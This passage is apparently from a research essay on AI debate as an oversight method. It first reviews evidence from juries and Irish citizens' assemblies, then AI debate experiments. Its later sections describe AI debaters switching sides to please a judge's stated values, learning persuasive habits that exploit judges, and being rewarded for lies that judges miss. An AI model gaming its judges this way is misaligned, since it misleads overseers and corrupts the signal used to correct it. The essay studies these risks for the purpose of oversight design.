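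Koehler measured what people thought the experts believed, and did not set out to test whether the comments changed people's own opinions. The two economists also never replied to each other, whereas in a debate the economist with the majority view could explain why the dissenter was wrong. Researchers could add a round of replies to Koehler's experiment and see whether people's estimates moved back towards the true figures.

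Equal time is often easier to defend on questions of value than on questions of fact. Economists' agreement about the cost of a carbon tax doesn't settle whether the tax is fair to people who have to drive to work, and economists have no special authority on that. But some moral questions are lopsided too. A forum that gave equal time to a defender of slavery would wrongly suggest that reasonable people still disagree about it. Someone has to decide which moral questions are open, and that decision is itself a value judgment.

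### A neutral editor or two opponents

A neutral editor can remove a false claim, add a missing option and say when the evidence is lopsided before anyone reads the briefing. But nobody may notice the editor's own mistakes. Each Scottish jury heard a supposedly neutral witness give the background before two witnesses spoke for wind farms and two against. Jurors found the introduction helpful, but they and the other witnesses questioned whether it was neutral. One witness complained that the introductory speaker had "nobody to cross-examine him".

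Opponents have a reason to find each other's mistakes, but no reason to mention an option that would help neither of them. All the Scottish witnesses whom Roberts and colleagues interviewed disliked the for-and-against format, most because the issue had more than two sides. Each considered their own evidence sound and their opponents' evidence poor. When each side accuses the other of getting the facts wrong, listeners need some other way to find out who is right.

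On the second day of the Scottish juries, after the witnesses had gone, two organisers acted as information officers. If jurors asked or seemed to have misunderstood something, the officers could refer them to the handbook or the witnesses' presentations. An AI debate could similarly include a third system that looks up sources for the judge but doesn't argue. The system's designers would have some of an editor's power, because they would choose which sources it could use.

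Oregon's experiments could be adapted to compare the two methods directly. Some voters would read the citizen panel's page, and others would read statements of the same total length by the two campaigns, with each campaign allowed to answer the other. Researchers would then test both groups on the same factual claims and ask them for the best argument against their own view. If the campaigns' readers did as well as the panel's, that would show that opponents can inform voters without an editor. If they knew the facts but could not give a good argument for the other side, the campaigns would have corrected each other's errors without helping readers understand why people disagreed.

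## Irish assemblies on same-sex marriage and abortion

A citizens' assembly ends with a vote on recommendations, unlike a deliberative poll, which ends with a survey. Carnegie UK's *Deliberative Case Study Citizens Assembly of Ireland* (2026) calls Ireland one of the most prominent examples of such deliberation influencing public decisions. Two Irish assemblies made recommendations on moral questions, and a majority of voters then agreed with them in national referendums. Those results do not prove that the assemblies judged well.

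The two bodies are easy to confuse, partly because 79 members voted for change in each.

| | Convention on the Constitution | Citizens' Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 2012–14 | 2016–18 |
| Members | 66 citizens and 33 politicians | 99 citizens |
| Chair | Tom Arnold | Mary Laffoy, a judge |
| Moral question | Same-sex marriage | Abortion |
| Time spent on it | One weekend | Five weekends |
| Vote for change | 79 to 19 | 79 to 12 |
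| Referendum | 62% yes (May 2015) | 66% yes (May 2018) |

### One weekend on marriage

The Convention took up same-sex marriage because of a political compromise. The Labour Party had promised marriage equality in 2011, but its coalition partner, Fine Gael, was lukewarm. The government put the question on a list of eight for the Convention to consider (Elkink, Farrell and colleagues, 2015, *Understanding the 2015 Marriage Referendum in Ireland*).

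According to the official report by the Convention on the Constitution (2013), a polling company chose the citizens at random from the electoral register, balancing them by sex, age, region, class and occupation, and political parties nominated the other members. The public sent in 1,077 submissions on marriage, according to the Irish parliament's record of its debate, *Third Report of the Constitutional Convention* (Oireachtas, 2013).

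On a Saturday in April 2013, members first heard from barristers and an expert on families. Three groups that supported same-sex marriage then had half an hour to speak, and three that opposed it, including the Catholic bishops, had the next half hour. The speakers over the weekend included the grown-up children of same-sex couples and a gay man who opposed the change. Members also talked in small groups and questioned a panel of commentators. On Sunday they settled the wording of the ballot paper and voted on three questions:

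- Should the Constitution allow same-sex couples to marry? (79 yes, 19 no)
- Should the new text require the state to pass a marriage law, or only permit it to? (78 for requiring, 17 for permitting)
- Should the state also change the law on the parentage and upbringing of children? (81 yes, 12 no)

The Convention's closing report, *Conclusions and final recommendations*, mentions an early concern about the politicians, who were more used to public speaking than the other members. The politicians can't have carried the first vote alone, because even if all 33 voted yes, at least two-thirds of the citizens must have too. They could still have persuaded some of those citizens.

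### Five weekends on abortion

In 1983, Irish voters added the Eighth Amendment to their Constitution. It protected the right to life of the unborn "with due regard to the equal right to life of the mother" (quoted in Carolan, 2017, *Considering the First Phase of Ireland's Citizen Assembly*). In practice, it banned abortion unless the woman's life was at risk. The Citizens' Assembly had to recommend what to do with the amendment.

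Recruiters went door to door to find 99 members who matched the population by sex, age, class and region. According to *When mini-publics and maxi-publics coincide* (Farrell, Suiter and colleagues, 2020), they turned away anyone who had campaigned on the Assembly's topics or planned to. Members read briefing papers and heard from experts, campaign groups and people with personal experience of the issue. Laffoy told a parliamentary committee that an expert advisory group was integral to selecting speakers (Oireachtas, 2017).

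The Assembly made little use of an adversarial format. Laffoy explains in the transcript of the final weekend (Citizens' Assembly, 2017) that members began with the facts, and that the organisers gave each side equal time only on the weekend when campaign groups spoke. The organisers' work was therefore closer to editing a briefing than to moderating a debate.

Members then voted in a fixed sequence, in which each ballot depended on the result of the one before. The results are in the Citizens' Assembly's official record (2017).

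| Ballot | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Should the article on abortion stay in full? | 12 yes, 79 no |
| 2 | Should the country delete it, or replace or amend it? | 39 delete, 50 replace or amend |
| 3 | Should the new text leave abortion to parliament, or deal with it directly? | 51 parliament, 38 directly |
| 4 | For what reasons should abortion be lawful, and how late in pregnancy? | Majorities for every reason listed, including 64% for abortion without any restriction as to reasons |

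If a majority had voted to keep the article on the first ballot, the voting would have ended there. Members could change the later ballot papers before voting on them. They added "any rights of the woman" to the matters that parliament would address, and expanded the list of reasons on the last ballot from eight to 13.

### How the order of the questions mattered

Campaigners for abortion reform had called for repeal, but a majority on the second ballot voted against simply deleting the article. This may be because the barrister Brian Murray had told members that deletion could have at least three consequences. Parliament might be free to pass whatever abortion law it liked, which Murray thought most likely. The courts might instead revive an implied right to life that some judges had recognised before 1983, or decide that a woman's right to autonomy usually came first. Members who wanted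 parliament to decide therefore had a reason to prefer a new text that clearly gave it the power.

Across the second and third ballots, members chose among three options: deleting the article, explicitly leaving abortion to parliament, or writing new rules into the Constitution. If everyone who voted for deletion on the second ballot voted for parliament on the third, they would account for 39 of parliament's 51 votes, and parliament would have been the first choice of only about 12 members. In a single vote among all three options, it would then have come last, behind deletion with 39 votes and constitutional rules with 38.

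Nobody knows whether votes shifted this way, because the ballots were secret. If they did, the sequence produced a compromise that a single vote would not have. But a different sequence could have produced a different result. If members had first decided whether parliament or the Constitution should control abortion, parliament would have won by 51 to 38. They would then have had to choose between deleting the article and replacing it with explicit wording. Members could always mark "prefer not to state an opinion", and the organisers ignored those votes when working out the majority. If the 38 members on the losing side had all done so at that point, deletion would have won by 39 to 12.

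In the last ballot, 64% of the members whose votes counted supported abortion without restriction as to reasons. Of these, 48% wanted a limit of 12 weeks, 44% a limit of 22 weeks and 8% no limit. Overall, about 36% opposed this kind of access altogether, 31% supported it up to 12 weeks and 33% supported it for longer. No position had a majority, but 12 weeks was in the middle, like the medium tax in the example of single-peaked preferences. If members preferred the limits closest to their own, 12 weeks would have beaten a complete refusal by 64 to 36 and any later limit by about 67 to 33.

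The government largely followed these recommendations. In May 2018 voters approved an amendment that replaced the article with a sentence allowing parliament to regulate abortion, and the law that followed set a general limit of 12 weeks.

### Who the members were and how they changed

The organisers did not let researchers ask members about abortion until the third weekend. Farrell and colleagues then asked whether the constitutional position should stay the same, and repeated the question at each later weekend.

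| View of the existing position | Start of third weekend | End of fifth weekend |
|---|---|---|
| Change it | 62% | 86% |
| Undecided | 28% | 5% |
| Keep it | 9% | 6% |

Most of the change in opinion came from members who had been undecided. Members without a university degree changed their views more than graduates did, but members who thought they knew little about the subject changed no more than the others.

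The Assembly already leaned strongly towards reform when the surveys began. Among members who took a side at the start of the third weekend, 87% wanted change. In a national poll at about the same time, which worded the question differently, the figure was 62%. Farrell and colleagues suggest that people with conservative views may have declined to join. Recruiters told people what the Assembly would discuss, and news coverage of the campaign for repeal was increasing.

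This imbalance makes the later shift hard to interpret. Undecided members sat among nearly seven supporters of change for every opponent, a setting where group polarization is likely. They may also have been responding to good arguments. Farrell and colleagues say they don't have the data to tell these explanations apart.

The Assembly's 99 substitutes could have served as a useful control group, because recruiters had signed them up in the same way as the members. Some later joined the Assembly, but researchers could have surveyed the rest to see whether their opinions changed too. The study instead compared members with the general public, who differed from them from the start.

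An earlier Irish pilot did include such a comparison. In *Assessing the impact of deliberation and information on opinion change*, Farrell, O'Malley and Suiter (2012) gave some people the same information as the participants but no chance to deliberate. They found that deliberation had an effect separate from that of the information. This shows that discussion can change opinions, but it doesn't show whether it did so on abortion.

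Suiter, Farrell and O'Malley's *When do deliberative citizens change their opinions?* uses data from an exercise held before the Irish Citizens' Assembly, which first met months after the article appeared in March 2016. People sometimes cite the article as evidence about the abortion debate because its subtitle mentions that assembly. It found some evidence that people under 65 with middling levels of knowledge were the most likely to change their minds. It also found that deliberation worked better in groups whose members differed, which is a reason to worry about an assembly with so few opponents of abortion.

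Many of these researchers also had ties to the institutions they studied. David Farrell led the academic and legal team that advised the Convention, and Jane Suiter was a member of that team. The Assembly's secretariat helped fund the study of the Assembly's members and had to approve the survey questions.

### What moved the voters

Religion and age explain much more of the 2018 abortion referendum result than the Assembly does. *The death of conservative Ireland?* (Elkink, Farrell and colleagues, 2020) analysed an exit poll of 3,779 voters. Only 38% of those who went to church at least once a week voted yes, compared with 83% of everyone else. The yes vote was 87% among voters under 25 and 30% among those over 75.

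The exit poll also asked some voters whether three statements about the Assembly were true. Those who answered more correctly were more likely to have voted yes, even after the researchers controlled for religion, party and attitudes to abortion. Trust in the Assembly made no detectable difference. Elkink and colleagues take these results as a sign that deliberation before a referendum makes people more willing to abandon the status quo.

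Other explanations are at least as plausible. People who wanted abortion reform had more reason to follow the Assembly's work, so their opinion may have come before their knowledge. The test may also have partly measured what voters thought of the Assembly rather than what they knew about it. One of its three statements, that only citizens in favour of repeal took part, was false, but a No voter who considered the Assembly biased might well have called it true.

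The study of the marriage referendum had found a similar pattern in a survey of 1,006 adults. People who knew more about the Convention or about what the amendment would do were more likely to have voted yes, while those dissatisfied with the government were more likely to have voted no. The survey overstated the yes vote, since 71% of those who said they had voted reported voting yes, nine points above the actual result.

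### Whether deliberation improved the country's judgment

Irish opinion on abortion had been changing for decades before the Assembly met. In 1992, voters approved rights to travel abroad for an abortion and to obtain information about it. According to politicalreform.ie's *Analysis of the abortion (8th amendment) referendum, May 2018* (2018), the share voting against the Eighth Amendment rose between 1983 and 2018 from 38% to 66% among men and from 25% to 72% among women. In *The 2018 abortion referendum*, Reidy traces the political divide over issues like abortion to economic growth and social modernisation since the 1960s.

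When the public already leans one way, agreement between an assembly and a referendum is weak evidence about the effect of deliberation. If 62% of people with an opinion wanted change, a random sample of 91 voting without hearing any witnesses would have produced a majority for change about 99% of the time.

Politicians also chose the questions. The marriage question came from a coalition compromise, and abortion was first on the Assembly's list partly because an independent member of parliament had made a referendum a condition of joining the government. If governments tend to give assemblies questions on which public opinion has already shifted, voters will usually approve the recommendations, whatever happens in the meetings.

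Even an unexpected referendum result would not show that the Assembly's recommendation was right. In 1983, 66.9% of voters approved the constitutional ban on abortion, and in 2018, 66.4% voted to remove it. If a two-thirds majority proved good moral judgment, both decisions would have been right. The 2018 vote does show that most voters were willing to accept the Assembly's recommendation.

Defenders of the assemblies argue that the outcomes look more certain now than they did at the time. Farrell and colleagues point out that well-funded No campaigns had swayed opinion in earlier Irish referendums on moral issues, and that journalists found the Assembly's recommendations more liberal than they had expected. They also note that opponents of abortion were among the witnesses, so members heard the conservative case even though few of them held conservative views.

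Other research suggests that deliberation before Irish referendums helped people to "vote correctly", which in this literature means voting as they would if they were informed, given their own values. By this definition, an opponent of abortion who votes no and a supporter of abortion rights who votes yes have both voted correctly. More correct voting would be a benefit, but it would not show that anyone's values had improved.

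The more convincing reply is that the assemblies changed what politicians did. Elkink and colleagues argue that the size of the Convention's majority pushed the prime minister, Enda Kenny, to endorse a marriage referendum even though he was instinctively conservative on social questions. Because every party had members in the Convention, none of them tried to exploit the issue afterwards. On this account, the assemblies mainly corrected politicians' beliefs about the public, rather than the public's beliefs about marriage or abortion. This is the researchers' interpretation, and we can't know what would have happened without the Convention, but it doesn't assume that the popular answer was right.

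The Assembly also produced details that an ordinary poll could not have supplied. Few people polled about repeal would have known that deleting the article might let the courts revive older rights. Members learned this and voted for clearer wording. However, what they learned was about the law, and people on either side of the moral question could have used it.

### The defeats of March 2024

Ireland has held four more assemblies since these two, and none is operating now, according to the Citizens' Assembly website. One of the four, on gender equality, met in 2020 and 2021 and led to two referendums in March 2024. About 68% of voters rejected an amendment that would have extended the constitutional idea of the family beyond marriage. About 74% rejected another, which would have replaced an article about women's "life within the home" with one about care.

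The government changed the assembly's proposals before voters saw them. The assembly wanted to oblige the state to take reasonable measures to support care at home and in the wider community. The government's text committed the state to "strive to support" the care that family members give one another. This was also narrower than the earlier Convention's proposal. The Citizens' Assembly's *Convention Reports & Recommendations* records that the Convention wanted to recognise carers "beyond the home" and give them "a reasonable level of support". Some carers and disabled people campaigned for a No vote because they thought the government's promise was too weak.

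The assembly had recommended protecting families not based on marriage, and the government's family amendment referred to "other durable relationships" without defining them. Opponents asked which relationships would count, and ministers struggled to give a clear answer.

Changes to the wording are only one explanation. Critics also blamed a hurried and half-hearted campaign. Some voters probably wanted to punish the government, and others wanted to keep the Constitution's recognition of mothers or its special protection of marriage. The marriage study gives some support to confusion and discontent as explanations, because in that earlier referendum people who knew less about the amendment or disliked the government were more likely to vote no. But the totals can't separate these motives, since a carer who wanted a stronger duty on the state and a traditionalist who wanted no change would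 both have voted no.

Defenders of the assemblies can fairly say that the country never voted on what the gender equality assembly had recommended. But if wording, campaigns and the government's popularity can explain why voters rejected proposals that began in an assembly, they can also help to explain why voters accepted others, which weakens the case defenders make from those successes. Anyone who counts the 2015 and 2018 votes as evidence that assemblies anticipate the public's considered judgment should count the 2024 votes against it, or accept that referendums are a poor test of an assembly's judgment.

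## How AI debate before non-expert judges differs

In courts, tournaments and assemblies, people try to persuade other people, whereas in AI debate the judge may be the only person involved. Several experiments have tested how well people judge debates between AI systems, but they used questions with known answers. Most of the evidence on questions of value still comes from human institutions, and its relevance to AI debate depends on how AI debate differs from them.

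### Human judges and factual claims

In experiments published in October 2026, Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people to judge claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, saw AI arguments, and then chose again. About half began with a false belief about the general topic. Some participants read a debate between two copies of the same model, while others heard from a single AI adviser, which argued for the false statement as often as the true one.

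| Procedure | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One person judges a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One person hears a single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A group judges a debate by majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| A group judges a debate, with confident votes counting for more | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains from debate and from voting were statistically significant, though the researchers calculated the voting results afterwards by combining individual verdicts. People who judged alone still did only modestly better than chance, and they had started from a lower score than the people who heard one adviser. The experiment is therefore better evidence that debate helps than of how much it helps.

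Confident judges were more accurate. Among people who had read a debate, 61% chose correctly, compared with 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. UK AISI's list of research questions had included whether giving more weight to confident judgments would improve training.

Weaker AI models improved little when they judged debates. Of five commercial models that judged without an implanted belief, only GPT-5.2 clearly improved, from 84.8% to 90.4%. Three small open models scored lower after the debates, though the drop was statistically significant for only one. The commercial models could probably already answer many of the questions, so they had less room to improve. Still, a developer that replaced human judges with cheaper AI ones could lose much of the benefit of debate.

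*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested 68 judges with strong prior beliefs about COVID-19. Half accepted the mainstream science and half were sceptical of it. The judges assessed claims that experts had already checked against journal articles, such as whether homemade cloth masks filter less well than surgical ones. They could question either two opposing AI debaters or a single AI adviser who argued for a randomly assigned answer.

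Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while the single adviser left it almost unchanged (61.4% before, 60.0% after). After debates, mainstream judges and sceptics were about equally accurate, at 71.1% and 69.0%. However, the sceptics also improved with a single adviser, and debate's advantage over the adviser was not statistically significant for them.

When judges began with the right answer and a single adviser argued for the wrong one, only 49.3% of their final answers were right. But both experiments made the adviser argue for the wrong answer about half the time, and a developer would hope for a more reliable adviser. The experiments show that an opponent protects people from an unreliable adviser, but they don't show that debate works better than a good adviser. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, found no overall advantage for the oversight methods they tested,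 although showing people arguments for both answers did help when the AI system was wrong.

These results provide little evidence about normative judgment. A sceptic can learn from a debate that surgical masks work and still think the state has no right to require them.

### AI judges and moral dilemmas

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four models debate 145 moral dilemmas and other contested questions, with a weaker model rather than a person as judge. The questions had no answer key, so the researchers could not measure accuracy and looked instead at what influenced the verdicts.

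The judge picked the same side of a given question about 85% of the time, whichever models were debating, and 78% of the time when it heard from a single adviser instead. The researchers suspect that the judge was mostly following its own prior opinion, but some of the dilemmas were easy, so one side may have had better reasons.

The researchers also described a judge whose values conflicted with the debater's earlier answers, then asked each debater to choose a side to defend. The models often switched to the side this judge would like, but rarely switched when given no information about the judge. This is a problem for the original debate game, in which the systems choose their own answers. An opponent might expose an answer chosen to please the judge when the question is factual, but on a question of value the opponent may have nothing to expose, and may also have chosen its answer to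 please the same judge.

### The differences at a glance

The table compares the basic version of AI debate, without extra safeguards, with the human institutions that it most resembles.

| Feature | Human institutions | AI debate | Which the difference favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill gap | Advocates know more than jurors but reason in familiar ways | The gap may become very large | Human institutions |
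| Balance between the sides | Often unequal | Usually two copies of one model | AI debate |
| Practice against judges | Limited to the verdicts of a career | Potentially many thousands of verdicts | Depends on the judge |
| Penalties for lying | Prosecution, professional discipline, loss of reputation | Losing the debate | Human institutions |
| Rules of evidence | Detailed in courts | Few | Courts |
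| Choice of judges | Often random, with some say for both sides in court | The developer chooses | Human institutions |
| Number of judges | Often a group that discusses the case | One judge, or many who vote separately | AI debate |
| Appeal | Available on limited grounds | None, but easy to add | Courts, for now |
| Affected people | Can often speak or instruct an advocate | Usually absent | Human institutions |

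Several of these disadvantages come from choices that designers could change. The skill gap and the amount of practice are harder to change because they come from what makes AI debate useful.

### Stronger and better-matched debaters

A debater who is much more skilled than the judge can help the judge by finding considerations that a weaker debater would miss. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with AI debaters who had read a story and judges who had not. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, and human judges did better than AI judges.

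Debate's benefit to non-expert judges may not last as the gap in ability between judge and AI system grows. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes earlier research that compared four oversight games. Debate worked best at a given gap in ability, but success rates fell in every game as the overseen system became stronger. Barnes's newcomers ranked tournament teams much as experts did, but they heard only human debaters.

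The gap between an AI system and a non-expert judge is harder to define on questions of value. An AI system may know far more than an employer about employment law or the careers of people who took time off. But there is no agreed way to test whether it also has better judgment about how much allowance Eve deserves for the three years she spent caring for a parent. A system can also be much better than the employer at predicting which arguments will persuade the employer, which doesn't guarantee that those arguments are good.

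A clearer advantage of AI debate is that the two sides can be evenly matched. In a trial, an experienced firm can face an overworked public defender or a defendant with no lawyer. In AI debate, the same model can argue both sides with the same resources, so a side is less likely to lose merely because its advocate was worse.

The two sides may still be unequal. In the experiment on moral dilemmas, every model did better when it argued for the side it had favoured beforehand. If two copies of a model both think the employer should interview Eve, the copy that has to argue against her is at a disadvantage, and the debate will lean towards the model's existing opinion. But the AI judge may have shared the debaters' opinions, which would produce the same pattern, so the disadvantage might be smaller with a human judge.

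Copies of one model can also miss the same things. Bowkis and colleagues warn that shared weights, data and training may make AI systems' outputs more alike than different people's. Two human lawyers with different backgrounds might be less evenly matched, but together they might notice more.

### Practice against the judge

Lawyers also learn what works on juries, but slowly. Suppose a habit of speech unrelated to the merits of the case raises an advocate's chance of winning from 50% to 55%. To detect the difference reliably, a lawyer would need to compare about 1,600 trials with the habit and 1,600 without it, which would take 320 years at ten trials a year.

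An AI system could learn such a habit quickly. Each session in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues took about eleven minutes, and at that rate people could judge 3,200 debates in under 600 hours. The system could learn the habit without anyone identifying or describing it, as long as debates that contained it were rewarded slightly more often than the others.

Whether debate helps depends on the judge, because it may amplify a judge's weaknesses as well as strengths. Liu and colleagues found that presentation style alone moved people's verdicts by 8.6 percentage points. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues found in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) that training with an opponent kept an AI judge's verdicts on maths problems more reliable than training without one, but they caution that value judgments may behave differently.

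None of the experiments with human judges described above trained its debaters on those judges' verdicts. The accuracy figures therefore apply only to AI debaters without such training, which could raise or lower accuracy.

### Penalties for lying

A witness who lies in court can go to prison, and a lawyer who misleads the court can lose the right to practise. Experts who testify also have reputations to protect. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue that AI systems are not bound by the "social norms and institutional structures" that make it reasonably safe to delegate work to people.

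In the basic debate game, the only penalty for lying is a higher chance of losing. Suppose the system arguing for Eve says that she led a project, and its opponent proves that she was only a junior member. The lie is a reason to distrust that system, but it doesn't show how the employer should treat the three years Eve spent at home. The judge may reach the wrong verdict by rejecting Eve because of the lie, but training may reward the lie if the judge ignores it.

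Courts can avoid this choice because they can punish perjury separately from deciding the case. Designers could do the same by letting the judge answer the question and then deducting reward from a debater for any statement the opponent proved false. This penalty might be more dependable than perjury prosecutions, since many witnesses who lie are never charged.

A penalty for lying would be less effective on questions of value. A checker can establish what Eve did on the project. If a debater says that three years of caring should count for nothing, the claim may be wrong, but the opponent can't prove that it is a lie. A system could also avoid the penalty altogether by exaggerating the importance of true facts.

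### Borrowing from evidence law

Courts also restrict what advocates can say, even when it is true. Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, relevant evidence is normally admissible, but a trial judge can exclude it if the danger of misleading the jury or causing unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. More specific rules limit the use of evidence of a person's character to show that they acted in keeping with it, the use of statements made outside court, and attacks on witnesses based on their past convictions or religious beliefs.

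Many of these rules exist because jurors make predictable mistakes. For example, three old burglaries may be weak evidence that a man committed a fourth, but jurors who hear about them may give them too much weight, or convict him because they think he deserves punishment anyway.

AI debate could adopt similar restrictions if developers trained debaters not to use certain kinds of argument, or if a mediator removed those arguments before the debate judge read the transcript. Using a mediator resembles a jury trial, where one person rules on admissibility and others decide the facts. Written debate has an advantage over a trial, because the mediator can delete a remark before the debate judge reads it, whereas jurors sometimes hear a remark that they must then try to forget.

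However, the long survival of a rule of evidence is a weak sign that it makes verdicts more accurate, because these rules did not develop only to find the truth. The law protects conversations between lawyers and their clients, which could help a jury, so that clients can speak freely. It protects some conversations between spouses for the sake of the marriage. Lawmakers may also have been mistaken about what misleads jurors.

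Defenders of the comparison reply that protections for clients and spouses are exceptions, which courts interpret narrowly because such protections get in the way of the truth. The legal system pursues many of its other goals elsewhere, for example through deadlines for bringing a case. The reply seems right about most rules, but it doesn't answer the worry that lawmakers guessed wrong. Unlike legislators, designers of AI debate can run the same factual debates with and without a rule and keep it if judges become more accurate. They can also drop the protections for clients and spouses, which serve no purpose in a debate between machines.

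That test needs an answer key, and the rules are also harder to write for questions of value. Suppose one debater says that Eve may take time off again because her other parent is getting old. An employer might consider this a reasonable prediction about her attendance, or the kind of reasoning that makes life unfair for people who care for relatives. A rule against the argument might be good, but whoever writes it decides part of the question before the debate begins.

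Emotional arguments raise the same difficulty. A detailed account of the parent's illness might bias the employer in Eve's favour, or it might help the employer understand what those three years involved. Jurors deciding who committed a burglary can often set sympathy aside without losing anything they need, but when the dispute is about how much allowance someone deserves, sympathy may be part of understanding the case.

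### Choosing and combining judges

Carro and colleagues quote a maxim of trial lawyers: "The case is won or lost in jury selection." In American courts, both sides can object to potential jurors, and the trial judge instructs those who remain. In an AI debate, the developer may choose the judges, write their instructions and train both debaters. Even a developer with good intentions could pick judges who share its ideas about fairness.

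On a question of value, the choice of judges can decide the result. Rahman and colleagues chose equal numbers of mainstream and sceptical judges, which was sensible for studying bias in each group. If the question were whether the state should require masks, an equal split would give the two camps the same number of votes whatever their share of the population. Developers could recruit judges at random, as the organisers of deliberative polls do, but they would still have to decide which population to draw from.

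AI debate has the advantage that any number of people can judge its transcript separately, and their judgments can then be combined. A jury usually has to discuss the case and agree, and mock juries that did so often awarded higher damages than their median member had favoured before the discussion.

The October 2026 experiments suggest that having judges vote separately works better than having them discuss the debate first. Reading a debate raised the accuracy of people in the discussion groups from 52.0% to 63.0%, though this gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. After they discussed the debate with one another, their accuracy was 62.2%. Requiring panels of three identical AI judges to reach a consensus made them less accurate, and judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. Discussion did raise the accuracy of mixed panels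 of seven AI judges from 58.3% to 64.3%, but those judges differed in both model and assigned personality, so it isn't clear which kind of variety helped.

Giving more weight to confident votes worked best when people judged questions of fact. It would be risky on questions of value, where confidence may reflect strength of feeling more than quality of judgment. In a debate about abortion, people who are certain of either side would count for more than someone who sees merit in both. Majority voting avoids this, though it will preserve any prejudice that most judges share.

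### Second opinions and absent parties

Someone who loses a trial can often appeal, but higher courts mostly look for legal mistakes and seldom reconsider the evidence, partly because they did not see the witnesses. The basic AI debate game has no appeal, but a second judge could read everything the first one read, with more time and better help. Developers could review a random sample of training debates this way, though not all of them.

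A successful appeal on a factual question might uncover a clear mistake, such as a quotation that the first judge misread. But if the second judge merely weighs Eve's three years differently, nobody can say which judge was right. Frequent reversals would still be useful, because they would show that the verdicts depended heavily on who was judging.

AI debate can also leave out the people affected by the decision. Members of the Irish assembly on abortion heard from people with personal experience of it, and litigants can tell a court their story themselves or through a lawyer. Two AI systems could debate Eve's application without either asking her anything. Designers could let her submit a statement and answer questions before the debate begins. This would make the process look fairer and also improve the evidence, since she knows things about those years that are not on her résumé.

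Having a human judge also affects how fair the result seems. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) starts from the finding that people see machines' decisions as less fair than human judges' decisions. People may therefore accept a debate's result more easily when a person picks the winner than when an AI does, though the person who loses may care more about who argued their side.

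### Whether human evidence carries over

The case for relying on evidence from human institutions is that the judge is still human when AI systems replace the human debaters. Many findings from courts and tournaments are about the audience, such as how jurors react to a large number or how people respond to a dissenter they think is pretending. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* proposed experiments with human debaters, and OpenAI said in its summary of the paper that the lessons "can be transferred" to machines.

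Some newer results support this. In the tavern-fight experiment, two opposed speakers helped people resist an expectation of guilt better than a single speaker did. Fifty years later, two opposed AI systems helped people with strong beliefs about COVID-19 more than a single adviser did. Because the questions and speakers were very different, the similarity suggests that something about hearing two sides helps people.

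Other findings should also apply to AI debate because they concern the question being debated rather than the debaters. When the parts of a dispute depend on one another, as in a town's budget, judging each part separately can produce a bad plan even if every advocate is brilliant and honest.

The argument against applying this evidence to AI debate is that no human advocate has been optimised against its judges on this scale. People have a lifetime of practice at noticing when other people exaggerate or hide something, but that practice may not work on a system trained on thousands of their own verdicts. Bowkis and colleagues, writing about AI systems that do alignment research, expect optimisation to concentrate mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them, and to produce errors that don't resemble human ones. If they are right, decades of research on how jurors respond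 to lawyers could miss the failures that matter most.

In an early experiment described in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, researchers hired half of New York University's debate team to argue about stories the judges had not read. According to Kenton and colleagues, debate was effective with strong human debaters but not with GPT-4. Later experiments with AI debaters had better results, so GPT-4 may have been too weak a debater. These results don't show what happens when the debaters are much stronger than any human, which is the situation AI debate is meant for.

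Tournament debate is the closest human example of optimisation against judges. Judges' habits changed how students spoke, even though students debated only a few rounds per weekend and had coaches who cared about things besides winning.

Defenders of debate can answer that the opponent is optimised too. If both systems learn a persuasive habit that helps either side equally, its effects may cancel out, and the better argument could still win. The effects don't cancel out when a weakness in the judge favours one particular answer, like the rhetorical asymmetry that may have pushed up punitive damages.
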